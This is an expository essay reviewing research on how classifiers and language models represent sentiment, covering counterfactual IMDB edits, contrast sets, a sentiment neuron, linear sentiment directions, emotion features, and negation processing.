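Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied. Each new version had to make sense and contain no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others made subtler changes, such as putting quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm or writing that a world was "supposed to be" fantastic.

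The researchers trained five models on 19,000 ordinary reviews and tested them on 488 reviews before and after the rewriting. They then added 1,707 rewritten reviews to the training data and repeated the test. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Rewritten reviews, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, over word counts | 84.3 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
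| Support vector machine, over word counts | 87.8 | 60.9 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | 86.3 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 86.5 | 64.3 | 84.6 |
| BERT | 93.2 | 88.3 | 93.9 |

A support vector machine trained on only 1,707 original reviews scored 80 percent on the originals and 51 percent on the rewritten ones. Because the rewriting reversed each review's sentiment, a model that ignored the edits would repeat its earlier answers and score 20 percent. That is a better baseline for the 51 percent than random guessing, the comparison Kaushik and colleagues make. Even this simple model therefore responded to many of the edits. BERT scored 93.2 percent on the originals, so it would have scored 6.8 percent on the rewritten reviews if it had ignored the edits. It scored 88.3 percent, so it must have labelled both versions correctly for at least 81.5 percent of the reviews. That is hard to reconcile with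 the idea that BERT had learned mainly surface features.

The experiment also found that models relied on some surface features. The word-count models gave high positive weights to "romantic" and "lives", and negative ones to "horror", "script" and "minutes". Workers seldom changed these words, so once the training data included the rewritten reviews, the words appeared equally often with both labels and stopped predicting the label. In another test, the researchers deleted from the training reviews every passage that the workers had changed. Word-count models and the LSTM trained on the remaining text reached 58 to 60 percent accuracy, while BERT scored 49 percent, no better than chance. The neutral parts of a review evidently contain some information about its label, but far too little to explain an accuracy of 80 or 90 percent.

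In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers made the edits instead of crowd workers. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the original IMDB reviews to 84.2 percent on the edited ones, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8 percent of the pairs. People scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews weren't harder to understand.

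Newer models have closed most of this gap. Gupta and colleagues found a best accuracy of 95.7 percent on these edited reviews and 94.5 percent on the crowd workers' versions. The models may have seen the originals during training, because Kaushik and colleagues took their reviews from the training half of IMDB, and the 2020 set contains the same number of reviews, 488, as their test set. That would explain the implausible best score of 99.6 percent on the originals. If so, the result on the edited versions is more impressive, since a model that had memorised the originals would tend to repeat the old labels. However, Gupta and colleagues also give 99.6 percent as the best accuracy on originals and edits combined. That is impossible if no model exceeded 95.7 percent on the edited half, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

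High accuracy on edited reviews rules out heavy reliance on genre, plot or actors, but a classifier could still achieve it by counting opinion words. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and those they inserted included "great", "good" and "best". A program that only counted such words would detect the difference. In the paper on competency problems, Gardner and colleagues confirm that the edited IMDB reviews show much the same correlations between words and labels as the originals. They attribute this to every edit having reversed the label, and recommend edits that do so only about half the time. The contrast-set study cautions more generally that these tests can reveal that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that it has it.

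### A single unit that follows sentiment

Another kind of evidence comes from inside the models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the units' final values after the network had read IMDB reviews. The classifier was 92.88 percent accurate using all 4,096 units, and applying a threshold to one particular unit was 92.30 percent accurate.

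The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it produced "A waste of time and money." However, some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences.

The unit was learned without labels, so quirks of labelling can't explain it. Keeping track of the reviewer's attitude apparently helps to predict what comes next. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), follows the unit's value through the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value drops after "lost" and drops further by the end of the sentence, whereas a tally of word polarities would not have changed over the neutral words "in the film".

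That is one sentence, though, and a running tally would also be a single number that separates good reviews from bad ones. On Yelp reviews, a classifier built on all the network's units scored 95.22 percent, slightly less than the 95.64 percent of a linear model that counted short sequences of words. The representation also became less useful as the text became less like a product review. The discovery shows that a network can learn to represent sentiment without labels, but it is little evidence of how well the network combines words.

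### A sentiment direction in language models

LLMs seem to represent sentiment across many units at once. A direction, d, is a list of numbers as long as a token's hidden state, h, and multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products measures how far the hidden state extends that way:

sentiment activation = h · d

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction representing sentiment in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. One of their methods subtracts the average hidden state over negative adjectives from the average over positive ones. Five methods gave similar directions.

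The researchers then used 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", to check whether the direction represents more than the polarity of single words. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the activation at "fail" is negative in the first layer but positive by the tenth. Such reversals occurred in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the method, though the sample is very small. A tally of positive and negative words couldn't reverse "fail" in this way, because it would still count the word as negative and could only add a separate weight for "never".

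Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia-2.8B uses the direction by removing it from the model's hidden states. They chose SST reviews that contained at least one comma and were classified correctly by the model, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the result by less than one percent.

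Removing the direction only at commas lowered the score by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must store information there about the words that came before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only reacts to individual words, though the stored information could still be just the sum of the individual word sentiments in the clause.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers find the direction. Tigges and colleagues also exchanged the activations in one layer of a smaller Pythia model between pairs of SST phrases with opposite sentiment. This reversed 53.5 percent of the answers when they used a method that searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the output, but only 12 to 17 percent with the four simpler methods. They acknowledge that the stronger method may overfit, and that the direction might be a blend of several more specific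 ones.

### What later studies add

Later work finds similar structure in newer models. According to *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), information about positive and negative sentiment is most concentrated in the middle layers of Llama models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for emotions, with a peak around layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 50 neutral prompts. Adding a "good news" direction to the hidden states made the outputs more positive on average, and subtracting it made 70 to 84 percent of them more negative.

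Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* that a single direction doesn't fully capture how models represent sentiment. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair of descriptions, they subtracted the hidden state for the bad outcome from the one for the good outcome. In each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, these differences pointed the same way on average, whatever the tone or audience. But in a typical single pair, removing the shared direction left 83 to 91 percent of the difference's length. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Much of it may reflect differences in wording unrelated to sentiment, so its size doesn't mean that most of the sentiment lies outside the shared direction.

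The best evidence that models do more than tally opinion words comes from a test in which only a number changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words from stories generated by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with doses from safe to dangerous. The activations changed with the dose, so the model evidently represents something about the situation as well as the words. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The test also concerns the emotions a situation would provoke, not a reviewer's opinion of a film.

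Abstract representations can still have crude links to particular words. In the same model, the direction for "angry" makes "fucking" more likely as the next word, and the directions for "happy" and "calm" make it less likely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards anger produced exceptionally profane and largely incoherent text, with an average coherence of 2.4 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for joy. These results concern text that models generate, but if the same links operate when a model reads, even a model that represents sentiment well could interpret "fucking brilliant" as angrier than it is.

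### Abilities that the answers don't reveal

The argument assumes that a wrong answer shows a missing ability. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. It tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts of the form "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer in 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, completing the second example with "bird", for instance.

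However, the models could process negation better than their answers suggested. Adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95 percent of the pairs, but often by too little to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promoted words that commonly occur with "fly" regardless of the negation. When they prevented those layers from drawing on the earlier words of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. These figures are the best results over all possible starting layers, so they slightly overstate how well the method works.

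*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* found that simple classifiers trained on Llama's hidden states detected sentiment up to 14 percent more accurately than prompting the model did. Part of that gain must come from the labelled examples the classifiers were trained on. The rest suggests that the model doesn't use all the information it represents about a text when it answers.

### Three explanations compared

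The same failures could occur in models that work in quite different ways. A classifier might simply add up the polarities of the words. It might combine words properly but often misread them. Or it might have an abstract representation of sentiment and poor default answers for text that expresses none. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Typos | Gibberish | Shuffled words | Negation |
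|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally of word polarities | A typo removes the word's weight from the total | The score depends on the constant and on the weights of unknown words or fragments | No effect | "Not good" is wrong unless the pair has a weight of its own |
| Sound composition, fragile word reading | A misread word spoils the meaning, and correcting the spelling restores it | The model combines misread fragments as if they were words | Little effect if there is one opinion, large effect if order matters | Correct if the words are spelled correctly |
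| Abstract representation, poor defaults | Little effect if the model rebuilds the word | A default answer that varies with the prompt and that a better threshold can correct | The label mostly survives, with too much confidence | The internal representation reverses, though the answer may not |

A linear model over single words only adds up word scores, so shuffling the words can't change its answer. BERT and RoBERTa do more than this, because shuffling changed about 16 percent of such networks' correct answers on SST-2. Much of BERT's behaviour fits a model that combines word meanings well but has trouble recognising misspelled words. The word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues placed in front of BERT recovered most of the accuracy lost to one deliberately chosen typo, so most of the loss came from failing to recognise the word. But trouble with spelling doesn't explain why RoBERTa is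 so confident about shuffled reviews in which every word is spelled correctly, which looks more like a poor default response to nonsense.

For LLMs, the third explanation fits best. They recover the intended word from many misspellings. Moving the threshold also restored much of the accuracy that GPT-3 and FlanT5 had lost to badly chosen prompts, which would not have worked if the models couldn't tell praise from complaint. The studies of sentiment directions support this explanation too, although most used small models.

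Under any of the three explanations, a model could also be using surface features. Even if it represents sentiment very well, the name of a politician or country can still affect its output. That would explain how the same LLM can classify most news sentences correctly but label some of them differently when the name changes.

Ordinary typo tests can't distinguish a model that adds up word scores from one that correctly combines word meanings, because misspelling "beautiful" in a favourable review should lower the score in both. Negated sentences could distinguish them. Suppose "beautiful" is misspelled in "The photography was not beautiful". A model that adds up word scores loses a positive word, so its score should fall. A model that combines meanings loses the quality being denied, so its score should rise towards zero, unless it has learned that "not" usually precedes praise and guesses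 that the misspelled word is positive. A model that recovers the intended word should hardly change its score. The first two predictions are reversed for "not terrible", so testing both phrases helps check for a general bias towards one label. The typo experiments on SST and IMDB give only overall results that combine negated sentences with the rest, so we can't tell from them which way these scores move.
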